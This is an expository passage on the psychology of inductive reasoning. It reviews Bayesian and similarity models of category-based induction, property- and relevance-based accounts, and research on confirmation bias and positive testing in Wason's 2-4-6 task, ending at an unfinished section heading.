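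The new experiment provides stronger evidence because the models made different predictions about it. Participants imagined that they were training to be vets and saw individual animals with a new disease. Some saw one chimp with the disease and others saw three. Those who saw three gave horses, cows, mice, dolphins and elephants a lower chance of catching it than those who saw one. The similarity-coverage model predicts no difference, because the greatest similarity between chimps and horses is the same however many chimps there are. By the size principle, one chimp favours "chimps and gorillas" over all ten mammals by 5 to 1, and three chimps favour it by 125 to 1. The effect was small but statistically reliable. The story about diagnosed animals encouraged people to assume strong sampling, so the effect may not appear where people have no reason to assume this.

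The model still depends on people's similarity ratings to build its tree. When Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced that tree with the real evolutionary tree of the ten species, or with one built from how words occur together in texts, the predictions were much worse. The model therefore leaves open Goodman's question about what makes things similar, although the question now concerns where the hypotheses come from.

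### Priors from trees, maps and food webs

A prior that merely counts groups treats all groups alike, however distinctive they are. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Theory-Based Induction*, replaced it with a simple theory of how animals come to have their properties. They imagined a property arising at random points on the branches of a tree, with every species below such a point inheriting it. The probability that it arises on a given branch depends on the branch's length:

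P(property arises on the branch) = 1 − e^(−λ × length)

where λ is the rate at which new properties appear. A species at the end of a long branch of its own is thus likely to have properties that no other species has, which makes it a poor basis for a general conclusion.

To test this, they asked 25 undergraduates to rank ten arguments, each generalizing from one species to all mammals. The new model's predictions correlated with the rankings at 0.54. Sanjana and Tenenbaum's model did far worse, at −0.43, because it ignores the lengths of the branches. Greatest similarity did slightly better than the new model, at 0.62, but with only ten arguments that difference means little. On the three earlier sets of data, the new model did about as well as Sanjana and Tenenbaum's.

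Kemp and Tenenbaum's *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009) gives a general method for setting priors. The modeller first chooses a structure that relates the categories, such as a tree, a map or a food web, and then a random process that spreads properties over it. A set of categories has a high prior if the process often gives a property to exactly that set.

For anatomical properties, the structure is a tree derived from 85 features of 50 mammals. The process gives each species a random number, so that neighbours in the tree tend to get similar numbers, and the species with numbers above zero have the property. The process can produce any set of species, but it produces sets of close relatives most often.

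They illustrate the calculation with cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys, which form 16 possible sets of animals that share a property. Suppose cheetahs have the property and monkeys do not. Four sets remain: cheetahs alone (with a prior probability of 0.05), cheetahs and gorillas (0.01), cheetahs and lions (0.08), and all three (0.05). These priors add up to 0.19. The sets that include lions account for 0.13 of that, so lions have a 68% chance of having the property. The sets that include gorillas account for 0.06, so gorillas have a 32% chance. The similarity models in the previous section have no obvious way to use the fact that monkeys lack the property.

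The tree model's predictions correlated with Osherson's specific and general judgements at 0.96 and 0.90. The similarity-coverage model reached 0.95 and 0.88 when it used people's own similarity ratings, but only 0.75 and 0.79 when it used the same 85 features as the tree model. Kemp and Tenenbaum also tried a model inspired by Heit's proposal, with the 85 features standing in for the properties that people remember. Its correlations were 0.70 and 0.27. It did badly on the general arguments because many sets of three premise animals shared no feature on the list, or shared only very common ones. People can apparently imagine groups of animals for which they remember no shared property.

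For a geographical property, a map should work better than a tree. Kemp and Tenenbaum told 20 people that certain Native American artefacts lay under some large American cities, and asked them to rank arguments such as one from Seattle and Boston to Minneapolis. The participants also drew maps of the nine cities. Correlations with the three sets of rankings were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.82 for a model that spread the property over a two-dimensional map, and 0.48, 0.39 and 0.67 for one that spread it over a tree. With animals, the tree model did better for general arguments, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.64 for the map model.

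For diseases, the structure is a food web and the process is infection. Every species has some chance of catching the disease from outside the web, and each infected prey species has some chance of passing it to its predators. Kemp and Tenenbaum set these chances at 0.1 and 0.6. Suppose the web contains only gazelles and lions. If gazelles have the disease, lions avoid it only if they catch it neither from gazelles nor from outside the web, so their chance of having it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64%. If lions have it, the chance for gazelles is only about 42%, because the lions may have caught it from outside the web. The argument from gazelles to lions is therefore stronger than its reverse, although gazelles are as similar to lions as lions are to gazelles.

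Kemp and Tenenbaum tested this model on judgements that Patrick Shafto and colleagues had collected. The participants had learned which species ate which in two food webs, one on an island and one made up of mammals. They then judged arguments about a disease and a gene. The table shows the correlations.

| Model | Disease, island | Disease, mammals | Gene, island | Gene, mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
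| Infection over the food web | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.075 |
| Random process over a tree | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Each model fits people's judgements well for one property and badly for the other. The species were the same for both properties, so no single prior over sets of species could have matched both kinds of judgement. The direction of infection matters too, since a model in which the disease spread equally in both directions along the food web scored lower, at 0.69 and 0.74.

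### Can the right prior explain anything?

Critics object that a modeller who may choose the hypotheses, the priors and the likelihood can explain any result. Kemp and Tenenbaum grant that some Bayesian model probably fits any pattern of data if its assumptions can be as complex as needed. They answer that a plausible model must have few adjustable values and agree with common knowledge about the subject. The infection model has two such values, both with an obvious meaning. The results in the table also show that a model with a sensible structure can fail badly when it does not suit the property.

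But the researchers themselves matched the food web to diseases and the tree to genes. Kemp and Tenenbaum acknowledge that their models do not explain how a participant who reads "has disease D" comes to think of food webs. They have made more progress in explaining where structures come from. Given enough observed features, Bayes's theorem can also compare different kinds of structure. In other work, they found that it selects a tree for animals and a line from liberal to conservative for the votes of US Supreme Court judges.

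The objection has more force when modellers change their assumptions to deal with awkward results. The 2009 tree model gives every species the same 0.5 chance of having a new property. With weak sampling, the probability of a general conclusion after one premise is

P(all mammals | one species) = P(all mammals) ÷ P(that species)

and this comes to the same number for every species. Applied to birds, the model would therefore find robins and penguins equally convincing, although nearly all of Osherson's students chose robins. Kemp and Tenenbaum suggest that people take "all" to mean "virtually all". Species near the centre of the tree then make better premises than remote ones.

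They use the same idea to defend people who commit the inclusion fallacy. No prior can make the conclusion about all birds more probable than the one about ostriches, so the theory does rule out ranking them that way, as most of Osherson's students appear to have done. But if "all birds" allows a few exceptions, ostriches may well be among them, and the students' choice makes sense. The defence is reasonable for that question, but Sloman found similar errors even when the wording left no room for exceptions.

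People may find an argument from brown bears to horses stronger than one from brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears to horses. Kemp and Tenenbaum's usual likelihood assumes weak sampling and cannot produce this result, so they switch to strong sampling. This change is easier to defend than the reinterpretation of "all", because an experimenter can tell people how the examples were chosen and see whether their answers change.

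### Too many sets to add up

Fifty species can form about a million billion sets, and nobody adds up that many probabilities before answering a question about horses. Kemp and Tenenbaum agree. Following a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr, they offer their models only as accounts of the problem a mind solves and the best solution to it, not of the steps the mind takes. This answers the objection, but it means the models can match people's judgements and still leave open how people reach them.

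Some of the sums have shortcuts. In the infection model, the probability that each species is infected can be updated from its neighbours in the food web, without listing every possible set of infected species. People might also consider only a few hypotheses at a time.

For arguments about anatomy, the shortcut may be similarity. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2003) generated 100 random trees of ten species and compared the predictions of several models on general arguments. Their mutation model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with those based on greatest similarity, but a correlation of −0.22 with those based on summed similarity. People who judge by greatest similarity would therefore come close to the Bayesian answer without considering any hypotheses. This would explain why greatest similarity works so well as a measure, but it also means that a good fit to the Bayesian model is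 weak evidence that people weigh hypotheses.

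## The view that people reason from what they know about the property

Kemp and Tenenbaum decided which structure suited each property in their models. Other psychologists think that everyday induction depends mostly on this choice. In their view, people decide which categories to extend a property to by considering what kind of property it is, what might cause it and how it could spread. People have little such information about blank properties, so experiments that use them may have made similarity look more important than it is.

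### Goodman's riddle

In Gelman's experiments, children learned one fact about one object and then judged whether it was true of other things. When they learned that an apple has pectin inside, they were more likely to say the same of things more closely related to apples. But when the fact was that an object had a little scratch, Heit reports, their answers followed no pattern.

Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 why people extend, or "project", some properties to new cases but not others. His best-known example is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in such predictions far more often.

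Even young children can change what they project within minutes, so a long record of past predictions cannot be the whole explanation. Heit describes a 1997 experiment in which Sandra Waxman and colleagues taught 4-year-olds facts about breeds of dog. At first, the children extended a new fact about collies to other dogs. Other children first heard that one breed finds birds and another pulls sleds. When they then learned that a third breed helps look after sheep, they tended to think this was true only of that breed. They had apparently worked out that a dog's job is the kind of property that differs between breeds.

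### Alike in anatomy or in behaviour

Some properties are projectible between one pair of animals but not another. *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning* (Heit and Rubinstein, 1994) reports three experiments that tested whether people measure similarity differently for each kind of property. In the first two, participants learned that one category of animals had an anatomical or behavioural property and judged the probability that another category had it too. Some pairs of animals were alike in anatomy and others in behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

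| Property | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Has a liver with two chambers | bears → whales | tuna → whales |
| Usually travels in a zigzag | tuna → whales | bears → whales |
| Has a liver with two chambers | chickens → hawks | tigers → hawks |
| Prefers to feed at night | tigers → hawks | chickens → hawks |

Participants made the strongest inferences when the kind of property matched the way the animals were alike. No single measure of similarity can explain this result, because changing the property reverses which of the same two arguments people find stronger.

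In the third experiment, participants rated how similar the animals were in anatomy or in behaviour. Both sets of ratings helped predict inferences about behaviour, but only the anatomical ratings helped predict inferences about anatomy. People may therefore treat anatomy as relevant to most properties of an animal and behaviour as relevant to only some.

Heit reports similar results for foods and household objects. Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy found that people group a bagel with other breads when they reason about its biochemistry, but with other breakfast foods when they reason about when people eat it. Charles Kalish and Gelman told 4-year-olds about glass scissors. The children inferred that metal scissors would share a use, such as dividing things up, but that a glass bottle would share the property of breaking in very cold water.

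A defender of similarity can say that which features count depends on the property, but then, as Goodman objected, the choice of features itself needs explaining. Some arguments are hard to explain even with this flexible kind of similarity. People find "poodles can bite through barbed wire, therefore German shepherds can" stronger than the same argument from Dobermans, although Dobermans are more like German shepherds in size, strength and temper. They presumably reason that if a poodle can do it, any stronger dog can. Heit suggests that people may instead already believe that some other fierce dog, such as a Rottweiler, can bite through the wire, in which case poodles would add more variety to the evidence than Dobermans. But this explanation also relies on what people know about the property.

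### Relevance theory

*A Relevance Theory of Induction* (2003) describes a conversation with a tree expert that led Medin, Coley and two colleagues to a more general account. They asked him whether a disease of river birches or a disease of white oaks was more likely to affect all trees. He chose the birch disease because birches are so susceptible that "if one gets it they all get it." On the next question he chose a disease of gingkos, because gingkos are so resistant that only a very powerful disease could infect them. He felt he had contradicted himself but still thought both answers were right. Each time, he had relied on the most striking thing he knew about the tree.

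Medin and his colleagues explain this with an idea from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication. In that theory, information is more relevant to people the more it changes or adds to their beliefs, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Medin and his colleagues propose that people expect a premise to be relevant to the conclusion, so they look for a reason someone would mention this premise and not another.

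People first consider what is distinctive about the premise category. If skunks have property X, it may have something to do with stripes or a strong smell, since squirrels have neither. People then compare the premise with the conclusion. If the conclusion is that zebras have property X, stripes seem the likely basis and the argument is fairly strong. If the conclusion is that onions have it, smell seems more likely. In both cases, the reader has given some content to a property that started out blank.

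### Causes and their direction

The link between premise and conclusion can also be causal. Relevance theory predicts that people will find "Grass has enzyme X, therefore cows have enzyme X" fairly strong, because cows eat grass and might take in the enzyme with it. If people went by similarity, they should find the argument weak. Relevance theory also predicts that people will find an argument from cause to effect stronger than its reverse, because the causal story comes to mind more easily in that order. This effect is called causal asymmetry.

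Medin and his colleagues tested these and other predictions on 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium. The students rated how convincing each argument was on a scale from 1 to 9, and the properties had names such as "property X12". American and Australian students rated seven pairs of arguments designed to test causal asymmetry, such as one from gazelles to lions and one from lions to gazelles. The average rating was 4.69 when the property could pass from premise to conclusion and 4.12 for the reversed arguments.

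All seven differences were in the predicted direction, but they varied in size. The argument from flowers to bees and its reverse produced both the smallest difference, among American students (5.00 and 4.90), and the largest, among Australian students (5.83 and 4.50). Each American rated both versions and each Australian only one, so some Americans may have tried to keep their two ratings consistent.

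Sloman's feature-based model predicts stronger arguments from animals that people know more about, so it predicts the opposite of this result if people know more about lions than gazelles. The students' written explanations also support the causal account, since 70% mentioned the causal link for the predicted direction and 49% for the reverse.

The view also predicted that people would sometimes rate a conclusion about two categories as stronger than a conclusion about one of them. Australian students gave "grass, therefore humans" a rating of 2.31, while other Australian students gave "grass, therefore cows and humans" a rating of 4.90. Cows link grass to humans, because cows eat grass and people drink their milk. As a judgement of probability, rating the two-category conclusion higher is an error like the inclusion fallacy, since cows and humans cannot both have the property unless humans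 have it.

These students had to find the causal link themselves, whereas the psychologist Bob Rehder told people the cause and measured how much typicality still mattered. Thirty students learned about invented categories such as Kehoe ants, whose characteristic features each occurred in 75% of the ants. They then saw one ant with a new property and estimated how many other Kehoe ants had it. Some students were given an explanation for the property, for example that the ant had a stinging bite because its blood was high in iron sulphate. Others were given a property with no explanation, such as parasites on the ant's eyes.

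Students who were given no explanation for a property estimated that it was more common when the ant that had it was more typical, as earlier research would suggest, but typicality made almost no difference when they were given one. In further experiments, explanations also nearly eliminated the effects of similarity and diversity, and people expected a property to be more common when its cause was more common. Because Rehder gave participants the explanation together with the property, his experiments show how people use a cause they have been given, not how often they think of one unprompted.

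### Knowledge that takes time to come to mind

Whether people think of a causal link depends partly on how much they know. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes an experiment with commercial fishermen and students. The participants learned that two sea creatures shared either a property or a disease called theta, and chose which other creatures would have it. The students relied on resemblance in both cases. The fishermen also relied on resemblance for the property, but they extended the disease to animals that eat the infected creatures and not to animals that the infected creatures eat.

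Even experts need time to use such knowledge. Coley and colleagues also asked musicians and composers to rate arguments such as "Beethoven and Bach use technique X, therefore Mozart does" on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave an average of 4.18 to arguments that should be strong if people go by similarity and 3.53 to arguments that should be weak, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Some of them evidently made other comparisons. One remarked that Mozart and Bon Jovi both use strong beats. Other experts, who were told to be quick and could answer after 3 seconds, gave averages of 4.24 and 3.02, much like people without musical training. Each group had only 11 experts.

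Shafto, Coley and David Baldwin found a similar effect in 64 students who reasoned about animals. The students learned that one animal had a gene or a disease and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another animal was to have it. Some pairs, such as tigers and parrots, shared a habitat but were not closely related. Students who had to wait 15 seconds gave these pairs an average of 4.05 for diseases and 2.93 for genes. Students who could answer after one second rated the two almost the same, at 3.07 and 2.92. For related animals from different habitats, such as tigers and camels, both groups gave higher ratings for genes than for diseases.

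These results suggest that the kind of knowledge people use depends partly on its availability, meaning how easily it comes to mind. Biological relationships come to mind quickly, while shared habitats take longer. This could explain why similarity predicts students' judgments so well when they rate long lists of arguments about blank properties. They know little about most of the animals, and the task gives them little reason to search for more. But a 15-second wait may encourage people to look for connections they would not look for in ordinary life, so the slower answers are not necessarily more natural.

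### Can the theory predict how much each factor matters?

Relevance theory has no formula for weighing effect against effort, so it cannot predict whether a causal link will outweigh similarity. Medin and his colleagues compared the two directly, for example by asking whether monkeys are more likely to share a property of bananas or of mice. Across six such comparisons, the causal arguments averaged 4.69 and the similarity arguments 4.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Australian students thought monkeys were more likely to share a property of bananas than of mice, but they thought a property of mosquitoes was more likely to extend to bees than to people.

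One of the theory's predictions failed. Adding a premise about mosquitoes to one about humans should have weakened an argument about oaks, because mosquitoes could pass a property to humans but not to trees. In arguments of this kind, the second premise instead raised the average rating from 3.79 to 4.19. Medin and his colleagues suggest that the causal link was not salient enough, and only 20% of the students' explanations mentioned it. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory is hard to refute if it can always appeal to salience afterwards. They acknowledge that effort and effect can seem "frustratingly vague", but argue that the theory is useful because it led them to choose arguments in advance on which other models would fail.

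Kemp and Tenenbaum agree that psychologists who appeal to people's theories rarely state them precisely enough to derive predictions, but their infection model shows that a prior can contain this kind of knowledge. Another of their models covers properties such as being heavy enough to trigger most pit traps. It orders animals by weight and assumes that those above some unknown weight have the property, so a light animal that has it is good evidence about heavier ones. The same reasoning would explain why the premise about poodles and barbed wire is so convincing.

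Formal models can also explain why the fishermen and the students differed. *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues) separates the general principle that eating can spread disease from specific knowledge of which species eat which. Students may know the principle but be unable to apply it because they don't know what eats what in the sea. *Combining causal and similarity-based reasoning* (Kemp, Shafto and colleagues, 2006) uses both causal links between properties and similarity between animals. For example, if ducks have a gene that produces a certain enzyme, geese probably have the enzyme too, because they are likely to share the gene.

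As with the infection model, a modeller still has to decide which knowledge applies. Coley and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out in detail how people select the relevant relation. Relevance theory suggests that the answer may lie in what is distinctive about the categories and in what comparing them brings to mind.

The result with grass, cows and humans is harder for the formal models to explain, because "cows and humans" cannot be more probable than "humans" given the same evidence, whatever the prior. A Bayesian could reply that the students did not have the same evidence. If they assumed that the experimenter had chosen the categories for a reason, the mention of cows was a clue that the property passes along the food chain, and a higher rating was not a mistake. Alternatively, cows may have reminded them of a causal path that they should have considered anyway. Medin and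 his colleagues propose telling participants that the premises were picked at random, which could help to separate these explanations. If participants believed this about all the categories, the mention of cows would no longer be a clue but could still remind them of the causal path.

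## Whether testing cases that fit one's hypothesis is a mistake

People choose their own evidence in Wason's number task, and psychologists have argued since 1960 about whether most of them choose it badly.

### What Wason found

The rule behind 2, 4, 6 was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Wason gave the task to 29 psychology students, one at a time, for up to 45 minutes each. Six announced the correct rule at their first attempt and 22 announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up in twos. One student never announced a rule.

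He had chosen a broad rule that includes many narrower, more obvious ones. Any three numbers that go up by two also fit his rule that the numbers go up, so a student who thinks the rule is "increasing by two" and tries only numbers of that kind will hear "yes" every time.

Wason compared each reason a student wrote down with the set of numbers it accompanied and with all the later sets, and counted the sets that were incompatible and compatible with the reasons. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right the first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no incompatible sets. The 22 also stopped sooner, after 3.68 sets on average, compared with 8 for the six who were right.

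One of the successful students, a woman of 25, began with 12, 24, 36, because the last digits are even and go up in twos, and then tried 8, 10, 12. Next she tried 2, 6, 10, which go up in fours, and 6, 4, 2, which go down. After 8, 54, 98 and three sets that began with an odd number, she announced "ascending numbers". A woman of 19 tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, and announced that one adds two each time. This was wrong, and her next three announcements were nearly the same rule in different words: the middle number is the average of the other two, neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and one always adds the same number. Her fifth announcement was correct. Wason compared such rewording to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on its wording and go on believing in the spell.

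Wason described his results as a contrast between enumerative induction, in which a person collects cases that agree with a conclusion, and eliminative induction, in which a person also looks for cases that would rule it out. He concluded that "very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs" when a situation does not look scientific. He thought they lacked what Popper had asked of scientists, a willingness to try to falsify their own ideas.

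McKenzie writes in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, a review of the field, that this tendency came to be known as confirmation bias. The label now also covers several other things, such as dismissing unwelcome evidence. Here it means choosing tests that one expects to agree with one's hypothesis. Researchers have begun to look for confirmation bias in this sense in language models, as in *Failing to Falsify* (2026).

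The ratio is not a pure measure of attempts to falsify. Each of the nine sets the 25-year-old tried fit the reason she wrote beside it. Several count as incompatible only because they break a reason she had given earlier, so she may have been testing new ideas rather than trying to refute old ones.

A person can also refute a hypothesis with a test that looks like confirmation. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, describe someone who believes the rule is "even numbers", supposes for the sake of argument that it is "odd numbers", and tries 3, 5, 7. A "yes" shows that "even numbers" is wrong, but an experimenter who looks only at the latest hypothesis will record an attempt to confirm it. Farris and Revlin report that students consistently reasoned this way when they had to come up with their own hypotheses. Wason's method partly allows for this strategy, because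 he would have counted 3, 5, 7 as incompatible with the earlier reason. The strategy also cannot explain the 15 students who tried nothing incompatible with any reason they had given.

### Klayman and Ha's reply

Klayman and Ha accept that people mostly make positive tests, meaning tests of cases that should fit the rule if their hypothesis is right. They call this preference the positive test strategy. They deny that it amounts to avoiding falsification, because a positive test can also get the answer "no". Whether it can depends on how the hypothesis is related to the rule. The five possible relations are shown here for the hypothesis "increasing by two".

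| The hypothesis | Example of such a rule | Can a positive test falsify it? | Can a negative test falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lies inside the rule | increasing numbers | No | Yes, 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| partly overlaps the rule | three even numbers | Yes, 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes, 4, 6, 2 fits |
| surrounds the rule | consecutive even numbers, going up | Yes, 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
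| shares no cases with the rule | decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes, 7, 4, 1 fits |
| coincides with the rule | increasing by two | No | No |

The fourth possibility cannot arise in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the rule and any sensible first hypothesis. In the fifth, the hypothesis is correct.

Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know which of these situations they are in. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who thinks that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising would work, running more commercials will never reveal the mistake, but a magazine advertisement might. If only prime-time commercials work, a daytime commercial will reveal the mistake and a magazine advertisement won't.

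"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases that should not fit the rule if one's hypothesis is right, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Popper recommended the second, and although Wason measured something closer to the first, the two happen to coincide in Wason's task.

### Which test is more likely to find a mistake

Suppose that the hypothesis and the target set, the cases that really fit the rule, each cover a proportion p of all cases. Let q be the proportion that belongs to both. The hypothesis then wrongly includes a proportion p − q. Because the two sets are the same size, it also wrongly leaves out p − q. A positive test picks a case from inside the hypothesis, and a negative test picks one from the remaining 1 − p. If the picks are random, the chances of finding a mistake are

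P(positive test falsifies) = (p − q) ÷ p

P(negative test falsifies) = (p − q) ÷ (1 − p)

Dividing the first by the second gives (1 − p) ÷ p. This ratio does not depend on the overlap q, so the learner can work out which test is better without knowing how good the hypothesis is.

For "increasing numbers", p is about 1/6, since three different numbers can come in six orders and only one of them is increasing. A positive test is then five times as likely as a negative test to falsify a hypothesis of that size, since (5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5. For example, if 100 of 600 cases fit the rule and 100 fit the hypothesis, with 70 in common, a positive test has a 30 in 100 chance of exposing a mistake. A negative test has only a 30 in 500 chance, or 6%, because the 30 cases the hypothesis misses are among the 500 that don't fit it.

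Positive tests have a greater advantage when the thing one is trying to predict is rarer. For a condition that affects 1% of people, a positive test is 99 times as likely as a negative test to find a mistake in the hypothesis. Negative tests are better if the thing occurs in more than half of cases, but Klayman and Ha think people seldom face this situation. They suggest that if 80% of a population had some disease, researchers would try to explain who is immune instead.

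The two kinds of test also find different mistakes, and one kind of mistake may matter more than the other. An employer who fears hiring incompetent people should check on the applicants who seemed competent, which is a positive test. A doctor who fears missing cases of a dangerous infection should check on the people who seemed healthy, which is a negative test.

Another way to find missed cases is to start with known examples. In the imaginary 600 cases, 30 of the 100 that fit the rule lie outside the hypothesis, so examining a known example has a 30% chance of revealing a missed case, against 6% for a negative test. Klayman and Ha count examining known examples as part of the positive test strategy. For example, meteorologists who want to know what causes tornadoes can visit places where the supposed conditions exist, which can show that the conditions are not sufficient. They can also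 visit places where tornadoes have occurred, which can show that the conditions are not necessary. Wason's students, however, had only one known example and could not ask for more.

Klayman and Ha extend the analysis to cases where the answers are sometimes wrong or the best possible rule has exceptions. A single "no" is no longer conclusive, and the learner should choose the kind of test whose chance of failing most exceeds the failure rate of even the best rule. If that unavoidable rate is the same for both kinds of test, the choice is the same as before. Under these conditions, a "yes" can also be more informative than a "no" when it supports a hypothesis that had seemed unlikely.

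### Why the number task is different

The derivation assumes that the hypothesis is about as large as the rule, but in Wason's task the hypothesis is far smaller. With whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are a million ordered sets of three. Of these, 161,700 are increasing and so fit the rule, including all 96 that increase by two. A positive test of "increasing by two" therefore cannot reveal the mistake, while a random negative test has about a 16% chance of revealing it. Ten random negative tests would reveal it about 83% of the time.

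However, people do not choose negative tests at random, and some are useless. Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998), in *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, point out that 6, 4, 2 and 1, 7, 23 both break the hypothesis "evens increasing by two", but only 1, 7, 23 gets a surprising "yes". Wason had made a similar observation. Only a set that breaks the hypothesis and still gets a "yes" can show that the hypothesis is too narrow.

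It is less clear that the students were wrong to start with such a narrow hypothesis. If 2, 4, 6 had been a random example of the rule, the size principle would have favoured "increasing by two" over "increasing" by 161,700 to 96, or nearly 1,700 to 1. Someone illustrating "any increasing numbers" would be unlikely to choose such a regular example by accident. Wason chose 2, 4, 6 deliberately, but his students had no reason to suspect this.

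### Two labels instead of one

If people fail because they do not try to disconfirm their hypotheses, telling them to do so should help. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried this in four experiments with the number task. In the first, they easily persuaded people to look for disconfirming evidence, but these people did not discover the rule more efficiently. In the second, they waited until people had formed a strong hypothesis before raising the possibility of disconfirming it, which also made no difference. In the third, people had to consider several hypotheses at each step and did worse.

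A much smaller change in the fourth experiment greatly improved performance. The experimenters asked people to discover two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED. A set was DAX if its numbers increased and MED otherwise, so the labels gave people the same information as "yes" and "no". Gale and Ball (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task*, put the success rate at about 20% in the standard task and over 60% with two rules.

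According to Klayman and Ha, people in the DAX and MED version made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated the two labels as two separate hypotheses and made positive tests of each. Suppose someone thinks DAX means "increasing by two" and MED means "increasing by some other amount". Trying 1, 5, 9 is a positive test of the MED hypothesis. If the experimenter answers "DAX", both hypotheses are wrong. In the standard task, the same three numbers would be a negative test, which people rarely think to make.

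Vallee-Tourangeau and New report that people with two labels try more sets in total, and that a larger share of those sets are MED. This does not contradict the finding about negative tests, because whether a test is positive or negative depends on what the person expects, while whether a set is MED depends on the answer.

Researchers disagree about why the labels help. One proposal is that people realise the two rules are complementary, so that whatever is not DAX must be MED. But Vallee-Tourangeau and New describe an earlier experiment in which people were told that a set could also be neither, and the labels still helped. They think the labels give people a reason to be interested in sets that do not fit the first rule.

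To test this, they gave 62 students the same rule to discover but varied whether the students hoped to find combinations that fitted it. The rule governed how three chemicals combine, and the students started from the amounts 2, 4 and 6. For half of them, a combination that fitted the rule killed plague-carrying rats. For the other half, it killed elephant calves that researchers were trying to cure of a parasite, so these students hoped to find combinations that did not fit. Eight of the 31 students in the rat group discovered the rule, compared with 16 of 31 in the elephant group.

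The students who wanted to save elephants tried 12.3 combinations on average, and those who wanted to kill rats tried 7.5. Some of the benefit may have come from trying more. The elephant group also found more kinds of combination that did not fit the rule, but not reliably more kinds that did. Combinations that do not fit the rule cannot by themselves show that "increasing by two" is too narrow, but they may have drawn attention to the order of the numbers. In any case, even without advice about falsification, people explored outside their first hypothesis when they had some reason to want what they might find there.

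### Small hypotheses and hidden ones

Klayman and Ha's result concerns a learner who has one hypothesis and wants to know whether it is wrong. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, consider a learner who wants to find the right rule among many, most of which the learner has not thought of. They compare this task to twenty questions.

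If all the possible rules are equally likely and the learner knows them all, the best test is one that would get a "yes" under half of them. Either answer then eliminates half the rules. Bruner's focusers worked through their cards this way, and it gives no reason to prefer positive tests.

Now suppose that there are 100 equally likely rules, each covering a random 10% of cases, and the learner has only ten of them in mind. If k rules predict a "yes", the test eliminates on average

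2 × k × (100 − k) ÷ 100

rules. A case that fits all ten rules in mind will also fit about nine of the other 90, so k is about 19 and the test eliminates about 31 rules. A case that fits none of the ten has a k of about 9 and eliminates about 16. The ideal test, with a k of 50, would eliminate 50. Small rules mostly predict "no", so nearly all tests are lopsided, and choosing a case that should get a "yes" makes them a little less so. If the rules covered 90% of cases each, the same reasoning would favour negative tests.

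Navarro and Perfors call the positive test strategy near-optimal when rules cover less than half of the cases on average. This applies to someone who has only some of the possible rules in mind, and the advantage over a negative test can be slight. For someone with just one of the 100 rules in mind, a positive test would eliminate about 19 rules and a negative test about 18.

Perfors and Navarro had earlier simulated this kind of search in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (2009), using 128 rules that each covered a fifth of the cases on average. The simulated learner could consider seven rules at a time. Positive tests eliminated rules faster than negative ones did, and the best strategy was to begin with positive tests and move towards halving as fewer rules remained. Navarro and Perfors note that people in a 1978 experiment did better with a similar sequence, in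 which they began by confirming and tried to disconfirm later.

The argument depends on each of people's hypotheses covering only a small share of the possible cases. To check this, Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Of the rules that at least two people listed, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or less. "Even" and "odd" cover half, but primes, squares and multiples of ten cover far fewer. The study was small and concerned single numbers, not sets of three.

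Logic does not require hypotheses to be small. For every small set there is a large one containing everything else, so the average set contains exactly half the items. Navarro and Perfors explain the preference for small hypotheses by assuming that members of a good category are more like each other than like anything outside it. A small category involves fewer comparisons, so its average similarity can be unusually high or low, while that of a large category tends towards the overall average. For example, "mother, father, daughter, son" is a very good category of relatives and "grandmother, uncle, cousin, brother" is a very bad one, but in both cases the set of all the remaining relatives is mediocre. A person who remembers only the best categories will therefore mostly remember small ones.

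They derive this from very weak assumptions. They treat the similarity between each pair of things as a random number and say nothing about how the things are related. The difference between similarity within a category of m members and similarity to the other M − m things then has a variance proportional to

1 ÷ [m(m − 1)] + 1 ÷ [2m(M − m)]

Among ten things, this is 0.104 for a category of four and 0.054 for a category of six. Categories of four therefore vary more in quality, and more of the very best categories have four members.

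Perfors and Navarro think the positive test strategy suits Wason's task because there are too many possible rules to hold in mind and most fit few number triples. Their argument is only partly convincing. Positive tests do eliminate some rules, since a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 rules out "numbers that add up to twelve". But the calculation assumes that the learner can't infer anything about one rule's predictions from another's, whereas the popular hypotheses in Wason's task are nested. Everything that fits "increasing by two" also fits "increasing by equal steps" and "increasing", so no number of positive tests of the first can distinguish it from the other two.

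### Whether people adjust their tests

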